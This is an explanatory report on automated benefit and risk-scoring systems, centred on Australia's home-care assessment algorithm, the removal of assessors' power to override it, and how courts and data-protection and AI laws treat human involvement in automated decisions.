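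This wouldn't detect errors that staff and the computer share, which are likely when both rely on the same form. To find those errors, the neutral assessors would also have to revisit some cases where there was no disagreement and collect the facts again.

A more direct test is to plant wrong results and count how many of them staff catch. Airports test security screeners this way, with software that adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. A job centre could do the same if somebody corrected each planted profile before it affected anyone. With child abuse reports, the risk of failing to correct a planted score in time would be too great. A child welfare agency can instead learn from accidental faults, provided it stores the score that staff saw and the data needed to recalculate it. The study of Allegheny County's fault was possible only because the county had both and was willing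 to disclose the fault.

Outcomes are of limited help because an agency often sees them for only some cases. If a hotline worker overrides a high score and nobody visits the family, the agency may never find out whether the child was in danger. Time logs are also of limited help. They can show that an official accepted a result after four seconds, too quickly to have read the file, but an official who kept the file open for ten minutes may not have read it either.

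Even complete records are easy to misread. In Allegheny County, the scoring fault lowered scores more often for Black children and raised them more often for white children. Workers investigated Black children about 3.5 percentage points more often than white children with the same displayed score, which looks like racial bias in how workers departed from the score. The gap almost disappeared once Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for the fault.

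## Australia's home-care assessment: assessors who may not change the result

Assessors in Australia's home-care system have to accept the computer's result even when they're sure it is wrong, and some say they want to change it. Polish job-centre staff could change the computer's result but almost never did. The Australian assessor visits or telephones an older person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels under a programme called Support at Home. When the programme began in November 2025, level 1 was worth about A$11,000 a year and level 8 about A$78,000.

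### From answers to a funding level

Two people handle each case. The assessor collects the facts, which can take up to three hours if the person has complex needs. An assessment delegate then approves the services and the funding level, using powers under the Aged Care Act 2024. The government pays outside organisations to carry out the assessments. Those contracts are worth $1.5 billion over five years, according to ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*, a note by the national auditor on a possible audit.

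Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law describe how the algorithm works. It has three layers:

1. what the person can and can't do,
2. how well their present arrangements meet their needs,
3. "compounding factors", which make care more complicated for one person than for another with similar abilities and support.

Assessors can use up to 11 clinically validated questionnaires within the form, about matters such as memory, mobility and depression. The criteria for each level are in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which have the force of law. But an official wrote in an internal email in October 2025 that the Rules contain only the first two layers. The Rules leave out the regression equations that give each compounding factor its weight.

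A separate algorithm sets the person's priority in the funding queue, so someone assigned the right level may still wait months for any help.

The form also has boxes for free text, which the algorithm doesn't read. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials defended the boxes at a Senate hearing by saying that assessors use them to write a support plan afterwards. The notes may well be useful for that, but by then the algorithm has set the plan's budget. As with the council's form, a note about a pan left on the stove would not change the result.

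### How the override disappeared

The department began building prototypes in 2020. In 2022, Flinders University oversaw a small "living lab", in which assessors tried the tool on actors playing older people. Julia Atkinson, a senior official in the department, told the Senate hearing that assessors could override the result at that stage. A national trial with real clients followed in April 2023.

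Atkinson's colleague Greg Pugh said that the government decided to use the algorithm through the normal budget process for 2024–25. According to evidence at the hearing, the decision to remove the override also came in the lead-up to that budget. But HelloCare (2025) reports that a guide for assessors from May 2025, at least a year later, still explicitly let them accept or adjust the tool's results. A month before the guide, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Consultation draft Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025) already contained a section of criteria for ongoing home support. The people who trained assessors and the people who drafted the law seem to have been working from different plans.

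The change reached assessors only just before it took effect. In mid-October 2025, officials were still exchanging emails headed "Dot points on override". The department planned to release a new assessment manual on 31 October, the day before the new system started, and wrote talking points for phone calls to the assessment organisations. If the tool recommended ongoing support at level 5, for example, the assessor had to accept level 5. According to the talking points, this was because the criteria in section 81-10 leave no room for a different ongoing level.

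Assessors may still use the software's override button to recommend a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care, or a place in a residential home, but not to give someone the next level of help in their own home. The software prompts for a reason each time, and the department said it would monitor the button's use and raise any misuse with the organisations as part of managing their contracts.

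In March 2026, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, said claims that an override had been removed came from "misunderstanding", according to HelloCare (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the May 2025 guide and his own officials' evidence. He may have meant that the live programme never had an override.

At the Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Atkinson called the delegate a check that the assessor had filled in the tool properly. She said the assessor's decision was "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the entries were "an accurate representation of the individual that I have just assessed". At a later hearing, Greens senator Penny Allman-Payne said, "The human is just inputting data." Australian courts have their own tests for what counts as a decision, but in practice the delegate has very little control over the funding level, despite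 having formal authority over it.

### What the trials tested

The department's main defence of the algorithm is that it rests on data from over 22,000 assessments. The national trial collected 22,002 of them in three months. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data for the department, checking whether they were complete, reliable and free of bias. It did not review the model built from them, and it said that whether the system could do without a human decision-maker was "out of scope".

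Taylor Fry understood that further testing would determine how much responsibility a person should keep. It thought the department might well leave the final funding decision to a human, and its opinion depended partly on that. It also thought it prudent to run such a system for a while without letting it affect anyone's funding. The review is therefore decent evidence that the trial data could support a first version of the algorithm, but not that assessors could safely lose the override.

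Some of the data was also sparse. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the scales for incontinence or depression, probably because the others had no symptoms that called for them. Memory tests were rare in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors to do them. Poor memory is a common reason for needing supervision at home, so the shortage would matter if the department used these tests to set the weights.

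In 2024–25, assessors completed over 200,000 more assessments, which the department then used to adjust the algorithm. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that no outside clinician, care provider or advocacy group checked the results of the final version. Blair Comley, the department's secretary, told senators it was "quite difficult to say" whether the final algorithm was 97% the same as the one the department had tested. He argued that checking each step was better than evaluating only the end product.

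Checking each step helps find badly worded questions and coding mistakes. But a small change to one cut-off can move thousands of people to a different level, and code that is 97% similar can give very different results for people near that cut-off. Pocock suggested a more direct test in which independent clinicians assess a sample of real cases and their levels are compared with the algorithm's. This would take a few weeks and a few hundred files. If the clinicians agreed with each other but not with the algorithm, the rule would be at fault. If they also disagreed with each other, the government's case for a fixed rule would be stronger.

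Such a test would still only compare the algorithm with expert opinion. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that expert opinion had already gone into the algorithm, because experts had used people's assessment answers to score how much support they would need. No study has shown how well the results predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them. Open Forum also argues that the errors of the 11 questionnaires compound when the tool combines them. This is only partly right, because random errors in separate answers tend to cancel when a formula adds them up. Errors in the same direction do accumulate, as when a proud man plays down his difficulties, which he will probably do on every questionnaire.

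### Why the government wanted a fixed rule

Under the old system, clinicians decided which of four levels of home-care package a person got. Pugh told the Senate that people with similar needs received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Around 20–25% of packages approved in 2024–25 were at level 4, the highest, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. Regional differences in older people's health are hardly enough to explain a gap that large, so some assessors were probably much more generous than others.

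Pugh also said that some people had received more than they needed, citing $4 billion in unspent funds. Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms* puts the balance at $4.2 billion across 293,000 people, or about $14,000 each. This is weaker evidence of generous assessments than it appears, because the old programme had no cap on how much a person could carry forward, so a careful family could save for a bad year. Others may have needed their full allowance but been unable to find a care worker.

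In *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), a transcript published by the department, Rae stressed that a person carries out every clinical assessment, usually in the client's home. Officials put the share done by telephone at about 24%. A fixed rule ensures that the same answers lead to the same level, but two assessors may still enter different answers for the same person, and one assessor may enter different answers by telephone than in the client's home.

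Critics have found cases that look inconsistent. HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026) recounts a post by someone whose parents had both survived strokes and had similar impairments. One was assessed by telephone and got level 2, and the other got level 7. MND Australia's *MND data raises questions over Government claim of fairer aged care assessments* (2026) reports that 71 assessments of people with motor neurone disease, a fatal condition that gradually paralyses the body, produced widely differing levels. Some variation is expected, because people can do far more in the first months of the disease than in the last. The charity's figures would be stronger evidence of inconsistency if they compared people at the same stage.

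### Right answers, wrong level

The critics mainly object to the rule. The department has repeatedly answered reports of wrong levels by saying that the algorithm relies on what assessors document. In The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, the independent MP Monique Ryan replies that the assessor's input might be right and the output "entirely wrong".

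Pocock told the Senate about an older man in his electorate who had very poor sight but could get to the toilet because he knew the layout of his house. The man couldn't see whether things were dirty or which medicines he was taking. Pocock said the algorithm had put him at level 2 because he was mobile and continent, and that any experienced clinician would have chosen level 4. The difference was worth about $14,000 a year. The man's daughter moved in and was using up her long-service leave while he waited for a reassessment.

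This could happen even if every entry is correct. The assessor truthfully records that the man walks and uses the toilet unaided, so the first layer shows a fairly able man. The second layer covers the help he already has. His poor sight might count in the third, as a compounding factor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mobile, continent person starts at level 2 and that compounding factors can add at most one level. The man then can't get above level 3, however carefully the assessor describes his eyesight. He is in the same position as the council's applicant with a 1 for washing, who couldn't be approved whatever the other answers were.

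If the second layer treats his daughter's help as meeting his needs, the reassessment could even give him less money because she gave up her leave to come and look after him.

But Pocock's account doesn't establish that the rule was at fault. The assessor may have failed to ask about medicines, or the man may have said he was managing. A second assessor could settle this by visiting him without seeing the first form. If the answers and the level were the same, the fault would lie in the rule, or in Pocock's view of what the man needed. If the answers changed and he got level 4, the fault would lie in the first inputs, and the department would be right.

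Providers' figures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Adrian Morgan of the provider Flexi Care told HelloCare that 37% of requests for a higher level had failed since November 2025, compared with almost none before. Either the new rule is too strict or the old assessors almost never refused a request. Providers also earn more when clients have larger budgets.

### Reviews sought and changed

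A client who disagrees with a level can ask the department to review it within 28 days. At the Senate hearing where Atkinson spoke, officials said they had received about 800 requests since 1 November 2025. They had finalised 181 and changed the decision in 24, or 13%.

Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that there had been 989 requests by early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. The department had finalised 606 of the 989. It upheld the decision in 92 cases and changed or set it aside in 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing.

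The department therefore changed the decision in 22% of all finalised requests, but in 59% of those where it either upheld or changed the decision. Neither figure is an error rate for the algorithm, because people who ask for a review mostly think their level is too low, and they or their families have the energy to argue. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 pace of over 200,000 a year, fewer than one in a hundred led to a request. Many people with a wrong level may not know it's wrong, especially as the department hadn't published the full formula.

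It would help to know why the 132 decisions changed. If section 81-10 binds reviewers as it does delegates, they can change someone's level only by finding a wrong or missing input. Reviews would then correct assessors' mistakes but not flaws in the rule, so someone whose answers were all accurate would lose a review even if the rule had produced the wrong level.

### Sending the form back

Until June 2026, the software locked an assessment once the assessor had finalised it. A delegate who found a mistake after the decision could request a correction within 42 days, but had no simple way to have an assessor fix the form before deciding. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes training materials for a new procedure from 29 June. The delegate returns the form, the assessor amends the answers, and the algorithm runs again. The delegate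 can then see both the original and revised results. *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (Egan, 2026) reports that a delegate can return the form only once per assessment.

Kathy Eagar, a professor and one of the tool's best-known critics, called the change a "potential workaround" that saved the department from admitting a problem. The case of the man with poor sight illustrates her objection. The delegate can now have a mistake on his form fixed in days instead of sending him for a reassessment. But if every answer is already accurate, sending the form back won't help him unless the assessor enters something less accurate.

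The new procedure gives delegates and assessors a reason to do that. A delegate who thinks a level is too low can't change it, but can ask the assessor to look again. Both know the level that the first answers produced. In the same month, the department also began showing assessors more of how their entries affect the level. Loan officers at the European bank also knew the first result and could try again.

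Allowing only one return should reduce trial and error. Storing both results is also a useful safeguard, because the same kind of record exposed the loan officers. The department could count how many amendments raise the level, and how often they do so by changing a single answer that nobody can verify. A large majority of increases wouldn't prove gaming, because delegates will mostly return forms when the level looks too low. Independent assessors would therefore also have to revisit some of these clients.

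### Do assessors shade their answers?

The little public evidence that Australian assessors distort their entries comes from a Facebook group for people who work in or use home care. HelloCare reported in February 2026 that someone who works as both an assessor and a delegate had described manipulating inputs to get better results for clients. This person said they recorded only what clients could or couldn't do and disregarded the help clients got from family and friends.

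This would work if the second layer lowers the level of people who already have help. An assessor who believes that a daughter's help meets the need but leaves it out is gaming the assessment. Leaving it out is closer to honest judgement if the assessor thinks the daughter is too exhausted to keep helping through the month. The same person complained that some assessors were "not being clinically accurate in their information", which affected the outcome. That could mean deliberate slanting, carelessness or lack of training, and it could lower levels as well as raise them.

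We can't judge how common this is from a second-hand report of a few posts. There is good reason to expect some of it, because assessors meet the client, often can't openly correct a bad result, and give many answers that are hard to check. In Wisconsin and Virginia, workers in a similar position did change answers. But Australian assessors have had less time to learn which answers affect the result. According to another HelloCare report (2026), one assessor who resigned compared the process to "Russian roulette", and people who find results that unpredictable can't steer them well.

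The department could investigate with the data it has by comparing the same assessors' answers just before and just after they lost the override on 1 November 2025. If clients suddenly seemed less able or seemed to have lost family support, while their diagnoses and ages stayed the same, the most likely explanation would be that assessors had begun to influence the result through the answers they entered instead of the override. The comparison would be imperfect because funding levels changed on the same day. The department could repeat it around 6 October 2026, when it published information about the classification algorithm, because in Colombia scores began to pile up at the cut-off after officials learned the formula.

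### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. Its main finding was that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman was concerned that assessors couldn't change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and that the public had no adequate explanation of how inputs produced results.

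The Ombudsman also found that the department hadn't complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. One called for plain-language explanations, a route to review, and public access to the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

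The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in the internal email about the missing equations that the tool was "not a black box model" and that outside experts could examine it. The official meant that the formula is simple enough to read, which is true of a few regression equations, while the Ombudsman meant that nobody outside could read it. The October publication may have changed this, but the Ombudsman said it wasn't yet clear whether experts could use the published material to reproduce people's results.

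The Ombudsman's report strongly supports the claim that the safeguards are poor. It gives little support to the claim that the algorithm is usually wrong, because the investigation did not test whether the levels were clinically correct or establish how often people got the wrong one. The report also weakens the department's defence, since the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

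The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision if a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to it, and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases.

### A bill, a committee and a promised route

The Senate had already voted to restore the override. On 2 July 2026, it passed a bill by Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, with only the governing Labor party against, according to Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026). The bill would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result. It would also give a right to reassessment to anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who thinks the algorithm was wrong. To become law, it also has to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor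 has a majority and the bill has stalled. In August, the Senate backed a motion to abolish the tool, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026), but the motion doesn't bind the government.

Rae said that Ruston's bill would cost $6 billion to $11 billion and lengthen waits for care by around five months. Egan calls these claims unsubstantiated. The minister's cost estimate assumes that assessors would mostly use an override to raise levels, and by a lot, because funding would barely change if they lowered levels as often as they raised them. He could be right, given the old system's record, but the estimate is also consistent with an algorithm that sets many levels too low.

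A Senate committee recommended in November 2026 that clinicians be able to override the algorithm and that the government review how much older people pay towards their care, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) says the committee's interim report calls for an immediate change in the law and blames flawed scoring for delays and for early admissions to hospital and residential care. Proving that link would require comparing admissions among people with similar needs but different levels of support. Yesil Science also points out that an override wouldn't repair the algorithm.

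The government prefers its own plan, which Rae described in July. A delegate would be able to escalate a case to the System Governor, the secretary of the department, who could then use discretion. Rae expected this to help only a "small number of people". A review process for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027.

The department would learn from each escalated case that someone thinks its rule has failed, which it would not learn from quiet changes to the form like those in Wisconsin. But the same department designed the algorithm, has to keep within the budget and would judge the exceptions, and the person deciding each case would never have met the client. Much will depend on how hard it is to escalate a case and whether the department publishes how many it accepts. An independent review of the funding and priority algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027.

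### The disability scheme

Australia is moving towards a similar arrangement for younger people with disabilities. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes plans for the National Disability Insurance Scheme to use computer-guided tools that generate a participant's budget from the facts a person gathers in a needs assessment. Critics already call it "robo-planning".

Distorted answers could be easier to notice in home care than with the disability tool. Home care has eight levels, so exaggeration should leave a cluster of cases that only just reach a level. If the disability tool calculates a separate amount for each participant, its records would show no such cluster, just as extra diagnoses leave none in Medicare Advantage.

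### Who can change what

The table sets out the powers over ongoing home support as they stand in December 2026.

| Who | Inputs | One person's level | The rule | The budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older person and family | Supply most of the facts | Can ask for a review within 28 days | No power | No power |
| Assessor | Enters the answers, and can amend them if a delegate returns the form | Must accept the algorithm's result | No power | No power |
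| Delegate | Can return the form once | Approves the level but can't choose another | No power | No power |
| Department | Writes the questions and the guidance on answering them | Can change it on review; from January 2027, should also be able to in exceptional cases | Designs and adjusts the algorithm | Advises the government |
| Government | No direct role | No direct role | Decided to use an algorithm and to remove the override | Proposes it |
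| Parliament | No direct role | No direct role | Can change the law, if both houses agree | Approves it |
| Ombudsman | Can examine how the department collects them | Can only recommend | Can only recommend | No power |

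## What courts and statutes count as a human decision

An Australian home-care delegate approves a funding level but can't choose a different one. A person's legal right to rely on the result, contest it or have someone review it can depend on whether that approval counts as a human decision.

### A letter that decided nothing

In December 2014, an officer at the Australian Taxation Office entered details into a computer template and sent the resulting letter to a taxpayer, Mr Pintarich. According to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*, he owed A$821,762.75 in tax and about A$344,000 in interest, and had asked the office to cancel the interest. The letter accepted a lump sum of A$839,115.43 and described it as including the interest. He paid, and the office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed more.

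In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges held that the tax office had never decided to cancel the interest. They thought a decision required a mental process of reaching a conclusion, which the officer hadn't gone through about the interest. The template didn't allow the officer to change the wording or the interest figure. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to adapt because departments already use computers to decide cases in bulk. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

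On the majority's view, typing facts into a system doesn't make the output a human decision, and the output may not be a decision at all. Pintarich therefore couldn't hold the office to its own letter. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, asks whether traditional doctrines still suit this kind of administration. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's result as the decision of a named official.

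The home-care delegate at least thinks about the case, but mostly about whether the answers are accurate. It isn't obvious that this amounts to a mental process about the funding level.

### Europe's ban and the word "solely"

In Europe, a finding that no human decided usually helps the person affected. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Safeguards are required in all three cases, and under the contract and consent exceptions the person can ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, explains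 that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies without anyone having to invoke it.

European data protection authorities said in joint guidelines in 2018 that a decision can be "solely" automated under the Article even if a person is involved at some stage. Otherwise, having one clerk enter the data would put almost any system outside the Article's scope. The authorities said that human involvement must be meaningful, which requires someone who considers the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. A person who routinely applies whatever the computer produces doesn't count.

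The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data regulator, explained in earlier guidance that a process might still be solely automated if a human enters the data and a system then makes the decision. The council's assessor would therefore not make the refusal a human decision by entering 4, 2 and 1 and watching the formula produce it.

### When the score is already the decision

Often one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. A loan applicant known as OQ was refused credit and asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details, and argued that it only prepared information while the lenders decided.

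In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

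The CJEU was worried about a gap in the law. A bank could avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each refusal, while SCHUFA could avoid it by pointing to the bank. OQ would then have had no rights against the only company that knew how the score worked. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties now fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

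Under this ruling, the law can apply to a rule-setter who never meets the applicant or signs anything. But nobody knows exactly how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the ruling to apply. A low override rate would not prove that a bank draws strongly on the score, because its staff may independently agree with it. The ruling also does not ensure that the facts behind a score are right.

### Britain rewrites the Article

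The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The change took full effect on 5 February 2026. The Data Protection Act's *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) sets the same test for the police, in the same words. It also says that anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person.

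Organisations can now make many more decisions by computer alone. They must tell people about such a decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if asked. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO as saying the law has moved "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Tighter limits remain for sensitive information, including health data. A British council that scored people's need for care would still face these limits, but a lender that used only income and debts generally wouldn't.

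The ICO published its draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) in March to explain the new rules. In *AI and recruitment*, Edwin Coe expected the final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO's position is that a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome.

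An assessor can easily meet the first half of that test, influence, without meeting the second, authority. The loan officers who deleted debts until the software approved a loan had plenty of influence, but the bank had given them no authority over the result. By requiring authority as well, the ICO avoids the odd conclusion that their cheating turned the bank's automated decisions into human ones. But a regulator could look at an organisation chart, see no human decision-maker and miss the person who controls a good share of the results.

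An organisation can also satisfy the test on paper by giving a supervisor an override button, even if the supervisor has 200 files a day and too little time to review each one properly. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Oversight and inputs in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate provisions for overseeing "high-risk" systems and for the data that go into them. These systems include many that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits.

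Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or council, to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Under Article 26(4), the deployer must also ensure that the input data are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, to the extent that it controls them.

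All three duties could be met while a client still gets a wrong result. A software firm could build a working override, a council could assign it to a trained supervisor, and a nurse could still enter a 2 for meals when the accurate answer was 3. The supervisor might never learn of the mistake, because the form looks normal. The 2 would be relevant, since the system needs information about the client's ability to cook. Relevance and representativeness are properties of the data as a whole, so one false answer needn't affect either.

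The GDPR places the duty to keep personal data accurate on the organisation that controls the data, not personally on a nurse who enters it.

The words "to the extent" are also open to dispute. An agency that takes its data from a municipal register might argue that it doesn't control what the registry clerk entered.

None of these AI Act duties applies yet. An amending law postponed them and, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, has been in force since 27 July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Some scoring systems may never be subject to the duties, because the Act isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people. It probably wouldn't cover the council's formula, since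 officials picked the weights by hand, but it might cover a formula that a computer had fitted to thousands of past cases.

### Arkansas: 286 questions and 23 tiers

American courts have dealt with home-care systems much like the council's, but on different legal grounds. For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas visited disabled people and used their professional judgement to set weekly hours of care. From January 2016, the nurses still visited, but an algorithm set the hours. According to *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Supreme Court of Arkansas, 2017), a nurse entered answers to 286 questions and the algorithm put the client in one of 23 tiers, worth between 6 and 81 hours a week. The nurse couldn't move anyone to another tier.

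Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with all daily activities, went from 56 hours of care to 32. The seven people who sued had lost an average of 43% of their hours. Across the programme, 47% of clients lost hours and 43% gained them, so the cuts alone don't prove that the algorithm was worse than the nurses.

Nurses scored many activities, such as eating or moving in bed, from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). Kevin De Liban, the plaintiffs' lawyer, found that some people lost dozens of hours of care a month if they scored a 3 instead of a 4 on one of a handful of items. He also found that one assessor had recorded no foot problems for a client who was an amputee, which was true in a sense but would hardly help an algorithm judge how much care the client needed.

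The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the cuts because the state had probably broken the law on making new rules. The state's 2015 public notice described a merger of two programmes and a rise in carers' pay but did not explain the new method of setting hours. The court did not hold that a nurse had to make the decision. In May 2018 a lower court barred the method for everyone until the state adopted it properly, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information*.

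A ruling like this can stop a rule that affects thousands of people, but the effect may be temporary because the state can bring back the same algorithm with a better notice. Arkansas tried an emergency rule, and the lower court held the department in contempt for it. The state's Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019, via Justia).

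The state couldn't simply return the decision to the nurses either. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* quotes an email from a federal Medicaid official saying that the government "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". While European regulators look for a person with real power to change the result, American officials wanted to keep that power away from the nurse because two nurses could give the same client very different hours of care.

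An earlier federal case concerned Ethel Jacobs, a bedridden 90-year-old with advanced dementia. The state cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reports that a judge restored the hours until the state explained its specific reasons in writing. During the trial, the algorithm's inventor, Brant Fries, worked through her case and found that the state's software had put her in too mild a category.

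### Idaho: a price for every answer

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho described how an assessor filled in a six-page inventory of a disabled person's needs and copied it into a computer form. The software started with a fixed sum and added or subtracted money for each entry. For one woman, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which brought the total to $30,167.94 before the remaining entries. The assessor chose between four levels of help with using the toilet, and "total support" brought more money than "assistance".

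Some of the entries came from a 20-page booklet of questions about skills and behaviour. The assessor added up the scores and copied them by hand onto three worksheets. The judge noted that a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, and that assessors could make mistakes in arithmetic and in judgement.

Idaho had argued on appeal in 2015 that calculating a lower budget didn't take anyone's property, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). This argument, which resembles SCHUFA's that it only prepared a number, also failed. The appeal court held that people had a property interest in their benefits, so a cut had to satisfy due process, the constitutional requirement of a fair procedure.

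In 2016, the district judge found that the tool itself violated due process because it was so unreliable. The state could use only 733 of the 3,512 records it started with to build the tool. Its own staff estimated that the budget would be too low for 10–15% of participants, but the state had never checked how many people this affected. Before the state abolished human reconsideration, reviewers had raised 62% of budgets. This suggests that the reviews caught a lot of mistakes, though, like the Australian review figures, it isn't an error rate for the tool.

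The appeals were also unfair. Hearing officers couldn't change a budget, officials gave no reasons for rejecting a claim after an informal review, and participants couldn't use the assessor's booklet as evidence. The booklet's publisher feared for its copyright and thought people might learn how to answer. The judge decided that the risk of uncorrected errors mattered more, and that a protective order could limit copying. He ordered the state to plan regular testing of the tool, let participants challenge the relevant pages of the booklet, and find each participant a competent helper.

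This ruling goes much further than the Arkansas one, because better notice alone wouldn't fix an unreliable formula. But it has been slow to change anything. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that the state still hasn't introduced a fair new system and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed things up.

### Proving that a wrong answer mattered

Finding a mistake on the form may not be enough to overturn a decision. In Nebraska, Nicholas Bessey's yearly budget for disability services fell from about $194,000 to $126,000. His guardian pointed out wrong answers about his medication, his need for help with meals, his unpaid support and his race. According to Legal Aid of Nebraska's *First Amended Petition for Review of an Administrative Agency Decision* (2026), the state upheld the cut because she hadn't shown that changing any of the answers would affect his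 funding level.

In other words, she had to prove that a different input would have changed the outcome. The petition alleges that the state's regulations don't disclose how it turns answers into levels, which would make this nearly impossible. Even with the formula, testing one answer at a time could be misleading. Suppose a client is 7 points short of a higher level and three wrong answers each lowered his score by 3 points. Correcting one or two of them wouldn't change his level, but correcting all three would add 9 points and move him to the higher level.

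The petition presents only one side of the case. But in August 2026 the Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would hire an independent firm to evaluate its use of the assessment (*DHHS to Pursue RFP Process for interRAI Evaluation*, 2026).

### Two ways to lose two points

The council's applicant with 28 points, two short of approval, may have been refused because the assessor entered 2 for meals when the right answer was 3. Or every answer may be accurate, but the formula has no term for the fire in her kitchen. The table applies each law to both cases, assuming that the law covers the council's system.

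| Law | Who has the duty | Wrong answer on meals | Accurate answers, but the formula ignores the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The council, and perhaps whoever supplies the score | A person with power to change the result may have to look again | The same |
| GDPR, accuracy | The council | The council must correct the answer | No help |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The developer | A supervisor must be able to reverse the refusal | The same |
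| AI Act, Article 26(4) | The council, if it controls the inputs | Probably no help | Probably no help |
| Due process, as applied in Idaho | The public agency | She must be able to see the scoring and dispute it | The agency must test the formula, though one bad result wouldn't condemn it |
| Rule-making law, as applied in Arkansas | The public agency | No help | Helps only if the agency adopted the formula without proper notice |

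Most of these laws apply to the rule-setter at least indirectly, and none places its duty on the assessor personally. They help less with individual mistakes than one might expect. Article 14 gives a supervisor the means to reverse the refusal but no reason to suspect that it is wrong. The accuracy rule helps only if somebody notices the wrong answer, and for that the applicant needs to see the form.

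### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, she thought the operators absorbed the blame and protected the technology's reputation in the accidents she studied, including Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447.

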